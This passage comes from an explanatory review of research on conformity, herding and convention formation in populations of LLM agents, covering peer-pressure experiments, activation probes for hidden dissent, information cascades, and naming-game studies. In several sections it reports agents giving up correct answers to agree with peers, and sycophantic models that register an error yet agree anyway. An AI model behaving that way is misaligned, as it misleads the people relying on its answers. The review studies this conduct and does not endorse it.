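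The prompts encouraged much of this conformity. They instructed opponents to share their thoughts "while fitting in" and described the others as supportive. When YS removed both, conformity rates across the eight models still ranged from 52% to 92%, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92% to 52%, while Kimi-K2.7 barely changed. YS goes too far in concluding that conformity emerges from the interaction itself, because the prompts apparently still identified who had endorsed the policy, in wording designed to discourage dissent. The scoring also counts a neutral statement as conformity, so an agent that avoids the question scores the same as one that praises the policy.

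The agents did misjudge their group. After the discussion, YS asked opponents what share of the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but GPT-4o-mini's agents guessed 66% on average and GPT-4o's guessed 49%. (YS also reports an average of 42% for Kimi-K2.7, but says that almost none of its agents guessed below 50%, and both can't be right.)

YS then inserted a message from an agent who voiced serious concerns and asked whether it was alone. Public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in at most 26% with any other model. A message saying that several people privately shared the concerns raised GPT-4o's figure to 64%. Announcing an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the policy lowered it to 25%. If the agents stayed silent only because they had misjudged how many others opposed the policy, the poll should have raised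 opposition the most, unless they didn't believe it.

Other experiments find gaps between public and private answers. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents from nine models decided alone and then read ambiguous comments from their peers. They often abandoned sound judgements, and groups converged on outcomes their members had not privately supported. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) quotes a Claude Opus agent explaining off the record that a senior coauthor's endorsement had made it "too costly to push back further". But the scenario had supplied that motive, and Hu and Qu found that models' explanations rarely mention the pressure that influenced them.

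The wording of a private question can itself create a difference between an agent's private and public answers. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), agents write a "PRIVATE" and a "PUBLIC" answer in the same reply, which hints that the two might differ.

Agents can also change their minds without saying so. *Believed but Not Said* found that when a false claim kept recurring in a discussion, agents privately adopted it but rarely endorsed it in public. A secret ballot in such a group would reveal more error than the public discussion.

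### Looking for an unstated fact inside the model

An LLM passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and the model converts the last layer's list into a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for signs of disagreement in the activations of agents that had given in.

Ni and Zou first looked in the agent's activations for its own answer to a multiple-choice question. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell the agent which letter to report, regardless of its own answer. The agent's own letter should still have shown up in its activations, but it ranked first in none of 1,000 cases. They therefore looked for a fact the model needs to reach its answer. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to get from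 the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Ni and Zou call Spain the bridge, and nobody in the conversation mentions it.

The experiment has four steps:

1. The model answers alone. Only facts it knows go forward, and it must also get each half of the question right separately. That leaves 3% to 9% of a collection of 45,595.
2. Three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome.
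3. The model answers again.
4. Just as the second answer begins, the researchers check whether the bridge is among the 100 tokens that the activations most favour, out of at least 128,000.

The last step required a way to turn activations from the middle of the model into words. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final step, which converts activations into words, to an earlier layer. But earlier layers may encode information differently, so the Jacobian lens first adjusts for this, using the average effect that changes in the earlier layer have on the last one. It then ranks the words the model is poised to say, even if the model never says them.

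The retention score is the share of readings in which the bridge is in the top 100, minus the share for an unrelated bridge. A score of 0 means Spain appears no more often than an unrelated bridge such as Japan. The table gives scores for agents that gave in, first with their original answer visible in the conversation and then with "(answer submitted)" in its place.

| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Retention score | Gave in, answer hidden | Retention score |
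|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the answer visible, the bridge clearly survived in three of the four models. The logit lens gave scores of 0.06 or less. The sizes depend on the cut-off. If the bridge has to rank in the top 10, Qwen3.5-4B scores 0.12 and the others score zero.

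Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer, but 89% of the time when that answer was hidden. This jump may matter more in practice than the retention scores, because designers who trim old messages to save space could make an agent much easier to sway. Llama, however, gave in less often with its answer hidden.

### What the surviving fact shows

Ni and Zou call these agents silent dissenters, but say that "dissent" refers to a premise the model represents, not to a belief. Even so, the word may be too strong, because the question mentions the Sagrada Família, and a person convinced that the answer was Rome would probably still think of Spain on reading it. The bridge also appeared, with scores of 0.21 to 0.50, in agents that gave the peers' answer without having answered before, so it need not be left over from an earlier opinion.

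The evidence of dissent would be stronger if the bridge could still change the answer. Ni and Zou tested this by pushing the activations towards the bridge. In Qwen3.5-4B, this brought back the original answer 41% of the time, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%, and the push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. These tests were exploratory, and Ni and Zou chose the strength of the push after seeing the results.

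A low score doesn't show that an agent has accepted the peers' answer either. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a wrong answer regardless of what they believed, the score was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models, although nobody had tried to persuade them.

Ni and Zou also had three copies of each model debate freely, and compared votes on the agents' stated answers with votes on the answers their activations favoured. After the first round of discussion, the vote on stated answers was more accurate in all four models (76% against 71% for Qwen3.5-4B, for example). The bridge test could be repeated only with Llama, because the other models produced too few agents that gave in. Llama's 29 such agents scored 0.20.

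The church example also makes the method look better than it is. In three of the four models, no agent gave in on capital-city questions, so the results come mostly from questions about birthplaces and universities.

### Does the right answer survive?

Studies of models under pressure from one person seem to contradict Ni and Zou. Using the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues found that the correct answer normally pulls ahead in the middle-to-late layers. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the correct answer never gained a strong lead, and the user's answer became dominant at around layer 19 of 32. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, tested three models on medical questions with misleading hints. They report that a late layer erases the correct answer, more thoroughly when the hint comes from a higher authority.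 (Wang's team found that a user's claimed expertise made almost no difference, even though both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, so this effect probably depends on the prompt.)

Kumarappan and Mujoo found that peer pressure acts earlier in the same model, in layers 14 to 18. Copying in activations at layer 18 or later from a run without peers restored about 96% of the lost probability of a correct answer. When they reset only the internal features that the pressure had changed most, the probability of the peers' answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but that of the correct answer rose by just 3.5. The rest went to other wrong answers. This suggests that the pressure had weakened the reasoning behind the correct answer, not just hidden it behind a tendency to agree.

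*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Pandey studied 12 models' attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. Many of the heads that respond most when a model judges a false statement also respond most when a user asserts a false belief. A similar set is active when a model follows an instruction to state a falsehood, which Pandey calls lying in a purely mechanical sense. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while the model's accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. Meta cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5% when it retrained Llama 3.1 70B as Llama 3.3, but most of the shared heads remained in place.

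Pandey concludes that sycophantic models register the error and agree anyway. The silencing experiment mainly shows that these heads help a model resist, because the rise to 81% comes from cases where Gemma would otherwise have disagreed with the user. It doesn't show that the error signal was just as strong in the 28% of cases where Gemma agreed. Pandey also tested pressure only from a single user, not a group of agents.

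The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers looked for different things. Before a model says "Rome", its last layers have to favour "Rome", whether the model is persuaded, flattering someone or following an order. In Ni and Zou's failed check with the letters, the agent's own letter was missing even when the agent was only obeying a coordinator. An overwritten answer in the late layers is therefore poor evidence that an agent has accepted the new answer. A surviving premise is also poor evidence of dissent. Kumarappan and Mujoo's result is harder to explain as compliance alone, because the change starts midway through the model and undoing part of it does not bring the right answer back.

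## How do early choices turn into herding across a whole population?

A population can settle on a wrong answer even when every member weighs the evidence correctly. Economists reached this conclusion independently in two 1992 papers. Abhijit Banerjee called the result herd behaviour. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, described situations in which people do best to copy their predecessors regardless of their own information.

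One of their examples is a paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee can't judge its quality perfectly, so hearing that another journal rejected it is a reason to reject it too. A third referee who hears of two rejections has a stronger reason, although the first rejection may have strongly influenced the second.

### A cascade, step by step

In the invoice example, the two possible subtotals are $408, which is correct, and $418, and they look equally likely beforehand. A long queue of agents answers one at a time. Each agent does the sum privately and gets it right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It sees what earlier agents entered but not their working, and enters whichever figure it thinks is more likely. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it picks either figure with equal probability.

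- The first agent has nothing else to go on and enters its own result.
- The second agent can infer the first one's result. If its own result matches, it enters that figure. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.
- The third agent may see two matching entries. Say both are $418 and its own result is $408. Two entries of $418 would occur 59.5% of the time if $418 were right and 19.5% of the time if it were wrong, so they favour $418 by about 3 to 1. Its own result favours $408 by only 7 to 3. Together the odds are about 1.3 to 1 for $418, and it enters $418.

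The fourth agent knows that the third would have entered $418 anyway, so the third entry gives it no new information. It is therefore in the same position as the third agent and makes the same decision, as does every agent after it. If the first two entries differ, they cancel out, and the third agent decides as if it were the first.

The chances after two agents, given that $408 is right, are:

- correct cascade: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595
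- wrong cascade: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195
- no cascade yet: 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21

Each fresh start has the same odds, so the chance that a cascade is correct is 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75.3%. About a quarter of populations therefore end in a wrong cascade. Cascades also start quickly, with only about 0.04% of populations still without one after ten agents.

Three such agents who vote without seeing each other's answers are right 78.4% of the time, which makes them more reliable than a queue of a thousand. The thousand agents together hold enough information for a near-certain answer, but almost all of it stays private. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the theory by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), contrasts this with a queue in which agents also see their predecessors' private results. That queue eventually reaches the right answer.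 When each agent alone is right 70% of the time, seeing only the choices yields about 18% of the possible improvement over a lone agent.

A cascade is also easy to break. Even when a thousand agents agree, the odds in favor of their answer are only 3 to 1, so if someone publicly announces one independent recheck that gives $408, the next agent whose own result is $408 will enter it. Overconfidence can also make a correct cascade more likely. In an example from the 2021 review, the second agent overrates its own accuracy and never tosses the coin. The third agent then sees two real opinions, and the chance of a correct cascade rises from 75.3% to 80.6%.

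Banerjee's version shows that cascades can form even when people have infinitely many options. Each person picks a point on a continuous scale and is rewarded only for picking the correct one. Some people have no information, and others have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless. Copying a predecessor's exact choice can then be better than choosing a point close to it, so a wrong choice can spread.

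### When does an early mistake last?

Real people put more weight on their own information than they should according to the theory. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) gives a condition for a mistake to last. If 95% of earlier choices went to the worse option, the next person must choose it with at least 95% probability, or that option's lead will shrink.

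Suppose only 15% of people would choose the worse option on their own, but 95% of people so far have chosen it. If the next person's chance of choosing it is halfway between those two figures, that chance is 55%. Later people therefore see a smaller majority and follow it less, and the better option eventually takes over. Van de Rijt reanalysed six experimental studies and found that the better option was recovering in each. In a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, the better option became dominant every time.

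The condition helps translate single-agent conformity into population effects. In BenchForm, GPT-4o gave up 24.4% of its correct answers when its peers were unanimously wrong, so a long queue of such agents should recover from a bad start on questions they can answer alone. A queue of Qwen2 7B agents, which gave up 95.3%, might take a very long time to recover. The agents on the public wikis took up an option roughly in proportion to its visible share, which puts them right on the boundary, where a lead neither grows nor shrinks on average.

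The proportion of others who have made a choice may not be enough to predict what an agent does, though. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, placed 1,000 agents on simulated social networks and told each one how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post. (They call the spread of a post a cascade, whether or not agents are ignoring their own evidence.) The agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and were told to maximise engagement. When 2 of the 10 accounts an agent followed had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

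A post's wording mattered most when few contacts had shared it. With one sharer among three contacts, agents passed on a post about gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. On a sparse network, the gun-rights post could spread from 1.6% of agents to about 73%. Baumann and Starnini could predict such outcomes from single agents' responses, but only when they measured those responses separately for each number of contacts.

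*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tests how models weigh other people's choices against their own evidence. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received one private clue, the decisions of one to three advisers, and the stated accuracy of each. A weight of 1 means a model values a piece of evidence as much as it should under probability theory. In a legal task where clues and advisers were right 55% of the time, the models gave the private clue a weight of 0.81 and the advisers more than 1.55. In a medical task (67% accuracy) and an investment task (70%), they gave too little weight to both the clue and the advisers.

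The three tasks differed in subject as well as accuracy, so the legal setting could be responsible for the difference. If accuracy caused it, models rely on others too much when others know least. Even perfectly rational agents end in a correct cascade only 56.6% of the time when their private information is 55% accurate.

### The Music Lab experiment

People often choose from long lists in which no option is the right answer. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied herding in this kind of choice. For the experiment, now known as Music Lab, they recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

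Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. Since the songs and the kinds of people were the same in every world, differences between worlds had to come from chance and from how participants reacted to one another.

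In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a column with the most downloaded at the top. In both, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds with counts than in the world without them, and a song's success varied more from world to world. Sorting the songs by downloads strengthened both effects. The best songs, judged by their popularity without counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

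Salganik and colleagues call this behaviour "reminiscent of (but not identical to)" information cascades. One difference is that a participant who picks a song because it is popular still hears it before deciding whether to download it, so private opinions keep affecting the download counts, whereas in a strict cascade they stop. Abeliuk, Berbeglia, Van Hentenryck and colleagues ran a similar market with science stories in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2017), and concluded that unpredictability depends on how a site displays its items and is not inherent to social influence.

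### The same experiment with 168,480 agents

Hashemi and colleagues ran a version of the Music Lab song experiment with LLM agents. For each of 13 models, they ran 17 worlds: one of 1,440 agents without counts, eight of 720 agents with counts but titles in random order (weak influence), and eight of 720 agents with titles sorted by count (strong influence). Every agent in a world used the same model, but each had its own age, gender, country and favourite genres. In the worlds with counts, agents saw them both when picking titles and when making recommendations, so popularity could help a song at both steps.

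The researchers used three main measures:

- *Market share* is a song's recommendations divided by all the recommendations in its world. Its share in the world without counts measures its appeal to that model.
- *Divergence* measures how far the shares in a world with counts depart from the independent ones. For each song, one multiplies its share by the logarithm of the ratio between that share and its independent share, then adds up the results. (This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) It is zero when the two sets match. If two songs each had half the recommendations independently and the counts turned this into 90% and 10%, the divergence would be about 0.37.
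- *Unpredictability* is the difference in a song's share between two worlds run under the same conditions, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs.

The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence, where the list was sorted. Divergence rose with sorting in 12 of the 13 models, but the ratio fell because divergence rose even more in people, who tend to choose whatever is near the top of a list. Most of the models showed little such preference when the order was random.

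Under strong influence, average unpredictability was 0.0239, compared with 0.0028 without counts. These numbers are small because the recommendations are divided among 48 songs. Between two worlds with counts, about 57% of the recommendations went to different songs, compared with only about 7% between two groups of the same model without counts. Groups of copies of one model make very similar recommendations on their own, but the counts were enough to make them diverge.

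To see how much the early agents mattered, Hashemi's team correlated the songs' shares among the first 30 agents in each world with their shares among all later agents. The table shows these correlations next to those between the songs' shares in worlds with counts and the songs' independent appeal.

| Population | Weak: first 30 | Weak: appeal | Strong: first 30 | Strong: appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
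| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models (5) | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models (8) | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

The gap between the two columns is better evidence of herding than a high correlation with the first 30 agents, because agents with the same tastes would make similar choices even without influencing one another. In Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, the first 30 agents predicted later choices almost perfectly under strong influence (0.998), while the songs' appeal hardly predicted them (0.118). For GPT-5 the figures were 0.889 and 0.815, so much less of the pattern can be attributed to herding.

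### Do the agents recover?

Hashemi and colleagues tested for self-correction by splitting each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half. A world passed if its ranking in the later half was closer to the independent ranking. They applied the same test to the original Music Lab data, and 15 of the 16 human worlds passed. In the human worlds, the average correlation with independent appeal rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence.

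Among the LLMs, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. A model that stays near its independent ranking throughout has little to correct, so a small change means something different for GPT-5 than for Gemma 3 4B. Hashemi and colleagues say that the agents might recover in a longer sequence. Van de Rijt's condition suggests why many didn't recover in this one. If agents follow the counts strongly enough, an early lead produces later choices that are just as lopsided.

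More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between divergence and a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of performance on many tasks, was −0.85. The eight models that don't reason before answering diverged 3.2 times as far as the five that do, and three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people. Reasoning and capability went together in this sample, so the results can't show which of them reduces herding. Reasoning models can still consider popularity, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in all its reasoning logs when counts were visible.

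*Position: Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology, Not on Model Scale or Alignment* (2026) reports the opposite trend. When agents assessed applications one after another, models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to the persuasive reasons that larger models give, which the song counts did not include. But the agents could also have made the same decisions separately, an explanation that Hashemi's independent worlds rule out for the songs.

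### How far the song results go

The comparison with people is rough because Music Lab participants listened to songs, while the agents read lyrics. People also downloaded songs for themselves and chose how many to try, while agents recommended songs to others and always tried four. Under weak influence, people saw a grid and the agents saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could show how much of the difference in results comes from the participants. The task of recommending songs to others may be especially important, because a song's popularity is reasonable evidence of what others will like.

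The agents also made their first choice from titles alone. Models conform more when they are unsure, so this design may produce unusually strong herding. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Divergence fell in all 13 models, though the differences between models stayed much the same.

All 13 models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and several are small or old. More capable models tended to herd less, so current models would probably herd less on this task. Hashemi's team expects this too, but warns that harder tasks, discussion and incentives to agree could increase herding. They did not test any of these factors, or populations that mixed different models.

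### Which papers do AI readers choose?

In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) ran the Music Lab design with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scientific papers instead of songs. Each agent saw the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, in random order and without the authors' names. It then chose which to read in full, with no limit on the number. In five of the ten communities of 100 agents, the agents also saw how many earlier members had chosen each paper.

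| | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers chosen at least once in five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Papers that made up 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Disagreement between communities | 7.3% | 10.6% |

Agents that saw counts chose fewer papers and concentrated on a smaller core. Chupilkin suggests that they may have raised their standards when they saw what others wanted to read, or inferred a norm from the group. The concentration remained when Chupilkin randomly discarded choices until every community had the same total, so the shorter lists don't explain it.

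The last row uses the same measure as the 57% figure for the songs, so these communities varied far less from one another than the song communities did. With equal totals, the gap between the two conditions was even smaller (8.7% against 10.7%). The papers that agents favoured independently also remained the most popular, with a rank correlation of 0.953 between the two conditions, so the counts mostly strengthened preferences that the agents already shared. The newer model may be harder to influence, but these agents could also see every abstract, while the song agents started with only titles.

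Chupilkin's second experiment suggests that resistance to influence is a poor explanation. It used 20 papers that had each been chosen by between 10% and 70% of agents when they saw no selection counts. In each of 20 new communities of ten agents, Chupilkin gave ten of these papers five fictitious earlier selections each and started all the others at zero. Chupilkin then swapped the two sets of ten in a paired community, so every paper appeared both with and without a head start. Agents chose a paper 60.00% of the time when it had a head start and 14.45% of the time when it didn't. The gap was just as large among the last five agents as among the first five.

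The two results are consistent if the agents readily follow selection counts but would usually have made the same choices without them. In the first experiment, the early choices came from copies of the same model, so the papers that took the lead were mostly ones that later agents would have liked anyway. The random head start removed this link between early selections and later agents' preferences. It may also overstate the effect of five selections on a real website, because only ten of the 114 papers had any selections when the first agent arrived. Part of the gap probably comes from papers that started with no selections losing readers to those with a head start.

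### What AI readers miss

Without counts, 24 of the 114 papers attracted none of the 500 agents, and showing the counts raised that number to 41. More of the neglect therefore came from the agents' shared taste than from herding. Hiding the counts would prevent only the herding, and asking more copies of the same model would probably add readers for few of the 24 papers.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found the same kind of narrowing in citations. Models chose what to cite from random panels of 30 papers, from a collection of 120, with no information about the papers' popularity. Every model concentrated its citations on a few papers and left others out far more than chance would explain. Human experts given the same panels showed no comparable effect.

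It is unclear whether the neglected papers deserved more attention. In Chupilkin's study, the agents' choices without counts had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the papers' citations and 0.04 with their downloads, but neither citations nor downloads are a good measure of quality, particularly for such recent papers. Even if each agent chose sensibly, a group that keeps reading the same papers would be more likely to miss a relevant result elsewhere.

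Popularity can also influence an agent before it sees any citation counts. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real papers that ten models cited had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in the same fields had 50 to 100. Models learn more about papers that other texts mention often, so they recall well-known papers more easily. An agent that then searches the literature and sees citation counts may favour those papers again.

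An early lead may change little for a paper that is outstanding or that no agent wants to read. Chupilkin's head start had its large effect on papers in between, where a few early readers, real or faked, could decide whether later agents read a paper at all. If agents' own citations then add to the counts that later agents see, an accidental lead could keep growing, as it did for many of the songs. None of these studies followed real citations long enough to show whether this happens, or whether human readers would correct it.

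## Can a group settle on something its members would not choose alone?

In Chupilkin's study, popularity counts mostly strengthened preferences the agents already shared. Groups can also settle on an option their members had no preference for, or even one they would have rejected. Researchers often study this with choices that have no right answer, such as picking one of two letters. Agreement then reflects the agents' habits and their influence on one another, not their knowledge.

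### The naming game

Speakers of a language agree on names for things without ever holding a vote, and the naming game is a simple model of how this could happen. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had LLM agents play it, usually in groups of 24 copies of one model:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from a shared pool of ten letters, which it sees in random order. Neither agent sees the other's choice beforehand.
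3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's prompt records both choices and the score, but only for that agent's own last five rounds.
5. The program picks another two agents at random and repeats the process.

The prompt tells each player to maximise its own points and doesn't mention a wider group, so players have no incentive to agree with anyone outside their pair. Groups of each of the four models (three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) still settled on a single letter. Groups of 200 did too.

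The random order in step 2 is important because a shared habit of picking the first name would look the same as a very fast consensus. In a similar game with ten names, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that agents from five models matched in all of the first 20 pairings, always by choosing the first name in the list, before they had influenced one another.

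### Where a group's preference comes from

Some letters won far more often than others, although each should win about equally often if the letters are interchangeable. The favourites differed between models. In some cases, the agents' individual preferences clearly explained the result. When agents could use the whole alphabet, for example, groups always settled on "A", which agents overwhelmingly chose on their first turn.

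The cause was less obvious when Llama 3.1 70B agents chose between Q and M. In 10,000 first turns, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference, but their groups favoured M. Flint Ashery's team found the cause by looking at how an agent responds to each short history it is likely to have. After one round, agents kept a letter that had matched (99.4% of the time) and dropped one that hadn't (97.3%), and they still chose the two letters about equally often.

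After two rounds, the agents no longer treated the two letters alike. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, agents chose Q only 45.1% of the time, though they would have chosen it 84.8% of the time if they treated the letters alike. Across the likely histories, M made up 56.3% of third-round choices. When more agents play M, more of them match on M, which leads still more agents to keep it.

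Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a collective bias can emerge among agents that are unbiased in isolation. The agents are unbiased in isolation when their memory is empty. But even a single agent responds unevenly to mixed histories, which the group supplies. A tester could find this uneven response by giving one agent invented histories.

### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery's team also tested how firmly a convention holds. They filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always play the other letter. Ordinary agents tend to switch after a mismatch and committed agents never do, so each failed round can only move agents toward the minority's letter.

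Above a critical size, a committed minority converted the whole group. That size ranged from 2% of the group for Llama 3 70B, or about one agent in 48, to 67%, a majority, for Llama 2 70B. In a laboratory experiment with people, it was about 25%. Groups were harder to move off the letter they favoured when starting fresh, and groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents. For most of the models, the critical size is the smallest that succeeded within a fixed number of rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time.

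### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the letters with 11 pairs of words, many of them socially loaded, such as "man" and "woman". They compared what agents chose on their first turn with what groups of 24 agreed on, and found three kinds of difference:

- *Amplification:* the group agrees on the word that agents already lean towards, more often than a single agent would choose it.
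- *Creation:* agents have no leaning, but the group does.
- *Reversal:* the group agrees on the word that agents lean against. Llama 3.1 70B agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", for example, but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

The standard theory of the naming game assumes that each player has a fixed leaning, and it predicts only that groups will amplify their members' leanings. The results also varied a lot between models. Agents from all four models had nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

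As groups grew, the outcome became more certain. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of agreements on "African" rose as follows:

| Agents in the group | Agreements on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The group size at which the result became nearly certain depended on the model and the words. It was two agents for Llama when choosing between "short" and "tall", and about ten thousand for Qwen when choosing between "Black" and "White". Large groups of Llama agents never agreed on two pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

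In a small group, a few lucky matches can fill every agent's memory with one word before any slight tendency has time to matter. In a large group the luck averages out, so the tendency matters more. Condorcet's theorem works in a similar way, but the tendency there is towards the truth rather than towards whatever quirk the model has.

Averaging out luck also helps to explain reversal. Flint and colleagues analysed very large groups by tracking the proportion of agents with each possible memory. For some pairs of words, a group that gets close to agreeing on either word will stay near agreement, so the starting mix determines which word the group moves towards. The dividing line need not be at half. If a group needed 70% of first choices to be "straight" to settle on that word, one that started at 55% would move to "gay".

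Most of these results come from simulations rather than live conversations. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have 1,365 possible memories. Flint's team measured each model's probability of choosing each word for every memory, then had a program draw choices from those probabilities. The simulations closely matched live runs, and bias also grew with group size when agents added short justifications. The method therefore seems sound, but it also shows that the groups' behaviour could be predicted by testing one agent thoroughly enough. A test with ten live agents would be less informative, because it could show a mixture of outcomes where a thousand agents would always reach the same one.

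### A thousand agents and two meaningless letters

The naming game rewards a match, so agents have a reason to agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed the reward and the agents' memory in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026. Half the agents start with "k" and half with "z". The program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of every other agent's current choice, and asks which letter it wants to support. It repeats this until all the agents agree or time runs out. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that groups of 50 GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents agreed in every run, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did.

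One formula fitted the behaviour of all ten models. Let m be the lead of "k", meaning its share of the group minus the share of "z". A 60–40 split gives m = 0.2, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. The probability that the next agent chooses "k" is

P = ½[1 + tanh(bm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and b measures how strongly the majority influences an agent. If b is 0, the agent ignores the list and picks at random, and if b is very large, it always joins the majority.

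For a lead to last, new choices have to reproduce it. If each agent chooses "k" with probability P, the lead among new choices is P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(bm). The lead therefore holds steady when

m = tanh(bm)

Physicists call this a mean-field equation, because every agent responds to the average of the whole group. They have long used it to describe magnets, whose atoms tend to line up. An even split (m = 0) always satisfies the equation. When m is small, tanh(bm) is close to bm, so a small lead grows if b is above 1 and shrinks if b is below 1. Growth slows as the lead gets larger, because P cannot exceed 1, and stops where the two sides of the equation are equal again.

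| Pull (b) | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Majority in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | none |
| 1 | 59.9% | none |
| 1.2 | 62% | 83% |
| 2 | 69% | 98% |
| 3 | 77% | 99.7% |

This is another form of van de Rijt's condition for a lasting mistake. At b = 1, an agent joins a small majority almost exactly in proportion to the majority's size, as the agents on the public wikis did.

Full agreement requires a stronger pull than a lasting majority. At b = 2, about 2% of agents hold the minority choice at any time. That is one agent in a group of 50, so the group soon becomes unanimous by chance. A group of 1,000 would have about 20 such agents, and they would all have to switch at the same time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia calculate that full agreement requires b to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

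In most of the models, b also fell as the list got longer, which limits the size of group that can agree. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest group in the study. These limits apply to unanimity, so a larger group can still have a large, lasting majority.

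Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that the limit comes from misreading long lists. When Itkin added the tally to GPT-4o's prompt, b stopped falling as the group grew, and the limit disappeared. Two newer reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, read the lists perfectly and had no limit even without the tally. (Itkin's limit for GPT-4o without the tally is about 900 agents, far above 80, partly because Itkin's definition requires only that b stay above 1.) If Itkin is right, a large group size does little to keep current models from following a majority, and it would do little to stop older models on a site that displays counts.

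### When the agents have a preference

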